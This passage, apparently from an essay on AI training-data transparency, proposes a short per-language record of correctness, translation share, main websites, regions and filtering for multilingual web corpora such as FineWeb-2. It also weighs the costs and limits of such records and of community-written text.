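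Training data was one of the AI industry's most closely guarded secrets, according to Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024). The Commission accepted that the way a company selects and mixes its data can be a trade secret, so it left the exact mix out of the form. The concern is reasonable, because the mix affects performance and a competitor could copy a good one for free. When Xue and colleagues changed how often mT5 was trained on each language, its accuracy in Swahili moved by several points.

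Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. The European summaries are partly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so a developer that listed the websites it crawled would be identifying possible claimants. The AI Accountability Lab gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

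These are good reasons to be careful with lists of websites and exact proportions, but much weaker reasons to withhold everything about a language. A company could report that native speakers found 90% of its Thai sample to be correct Thai without exposing copyrighted work or revealing much about how it built its training data. It could also give each language's share as a range, such as 0.1% to 0.3%, which would be enough to show Thai users whether the model was trained on a lot of Thai or hardly any.

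None of the 14 open releases met the language item, probably because nobody had required a table of languages and making one takes work. Secrecy can't explain the omission, since their data is already available for inspection.

### A short record for each language

The audits suggest five facts that developers should publish about each language in a corpus, alongside its number of documents and its share of training:

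- **Share checked as correct.** Someone who reads the language should judge a random sample, and the record should give its size.
- **Share translated.** Readers can mark pages that seem translated, and software can look for sentences that appear in many languages. Both methods miss some translations, so the record should give the method used.
- **Main websites.** The ten largest, with their shares of the words, would show whether a folder is mostly Bible verses, state media or spam.
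- **Regions.** The record should give the share linked to each country and the share with no link, which will often be the largest.
- **Text removed by filters.** This means the number of documents before and after each filter, with a public sample of the rejected ones. Without it, a reader can't see that a blocklist has removed a group's writing.

This is much shorter than a data statement or datasheet, and it leaves out the writers' ages and first languages, which a crawl can't supply.

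Slovak in FineWeb-2 is a good test because Šuppa and colleagues have audited it closely. The record below uses only figures from the audits and from FineWeb-2's developers.

| Field | Slovak in FineWeb-2 |
|---|---|
| Documents | 26.5 million |
| Share checked as correct | **Blank.** A native speaker judged only documents that looked suspicious. The makers' word-list test estimated contamination below 10%. |
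| Share translated | **Blank** |
| Main websites | One free hosting service: 1.4 million spam pages, or 5.3% of documents and 12.3% of words. Others: **blank** |
| Regions | **Blank**, but anyone can count the labels in the index that Al Ghussin and colleagues released |
| Text removed by filters | The makers did not use their word-list filter on Slovak. Other filters: **blank** |

Even a language with its own audit has a mostly empty record, but the blanks would be fairly easy to fill. Hugging Face could count the documents entering and leaving each filter the next time it runs the filters. Anyone can rank the websites using the addresses stored with the documents. A Slovak speaker could estimate the two missing shares by reading 400 random pages, which would take about a day.

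The record for English in C4 would be much fuller, but only because Dodge and colleagues audited the corpus in detail, and they were working in the language with the best tools.

Hugging Face would have to publish such records only once for all developers who use FineWeb-2. Each developer could then link to those records and describe its own changes. Islam and Zaman similarly recommend that, for successive models, each release include a note identifying which older descriptions still apply.

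### What would the records cost, and what would they miss?

Reading 400 pages from each of the 203 largest entries in FineWeb-2 would take about 34 weeks of full-time work at a minute a page. Finding and paying readers of some 200 languages would be harder, and for many of the remaining 1,665 entries there may be nobody available who is used to this kind of work.

Software can help fill in documentation forms, but people still have to check the text. A program can copy a published error rate into a form, for example, but there is no rate to copy for Slovak pages if nobody has checked them. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to fill in the 30 standard Croissant fields from 602 papers about datasets. On average, the papers contained information for 64% of the fields. Nearly all gave the dataset's name and creators, but fewer than a quarter gave the data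 collection period.

Many of the figures, especially those for regions, would also be uncertain, and a bare percentage would look more precise than it is. Giving the method and date for each figure would at least let readers decide how far to trust it.

A worse risk is treating the labels as descriptions of people. If a record for Arabic links 6% of the text to Morocco, a developer might conclude that the corpus covers Moroccan culture, although the 6% could be mostly Casablanca newspapers. Moroccans in Brussels who write on Belgian sites would count towards Belgium, and Amazigh Moroccans who write in Arabic would not appear as a group. Adding tags for ethnicity or religion would make this worse, because software would have to guess them and some writers would have good reasons not to want the label. A short comment from people who know the language would be more useful. For example, a Moroccan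 reader could explain that the sample contained plenty of football news and almost nothing about family life.

Disclosing a gap also doesn't fill it, and may encourage developers to fill it badly. If critics judged companies by the amount of text in each language, the easiest response would be to translate English pages. The translated Maltese corpus from Idahl and colleagues is already much larger than the ordinary Maltese web text, yet Maltese speakers wrote none of the originals. A record therefore needs to report how much of the text is translated alongside the total amount.

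### Asking communities for text

Developers can ask speakers for text instead of describing what a crawler happened to find. Aya, a volunteer project in 65 languages, is a well-documented example, although Cohere's research arm started it rather than the communities. This gave the organisers cultural content and some details about the writers.

Building the collection mainly took people's time. If each of the 204,114 pairs took five minutes to write or correct, the volunteers spent about 17,000 hours on them, or more than eight years of full-time work. If each pair had 200 tokens, the collection would contain about 41 million tokens, about a fifteenth the size of mC4's Punjabi text. Projects like this can supply good instruction data and tests, but not enough text to replace the web for pretraining.

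Text written by a language's speakers can lack variety too. One person wrote all of Aya's Zulu pairs, so documentation for community-written text should also include the number of contributors and the share written by the most active ones.

A cheaper option is for people who know a language to choose websites and let software collect the text. Artetxe and colleagues built the Basque corpus EusCrawl this way. It has about ten times as many tokens as all of Aya is estimated to have, although most of it is news. But Basque had 33 suitable websites. In a language with almost none, speakers would have to write or record something new, and someone would have to pay them or persuade them to volunteer.
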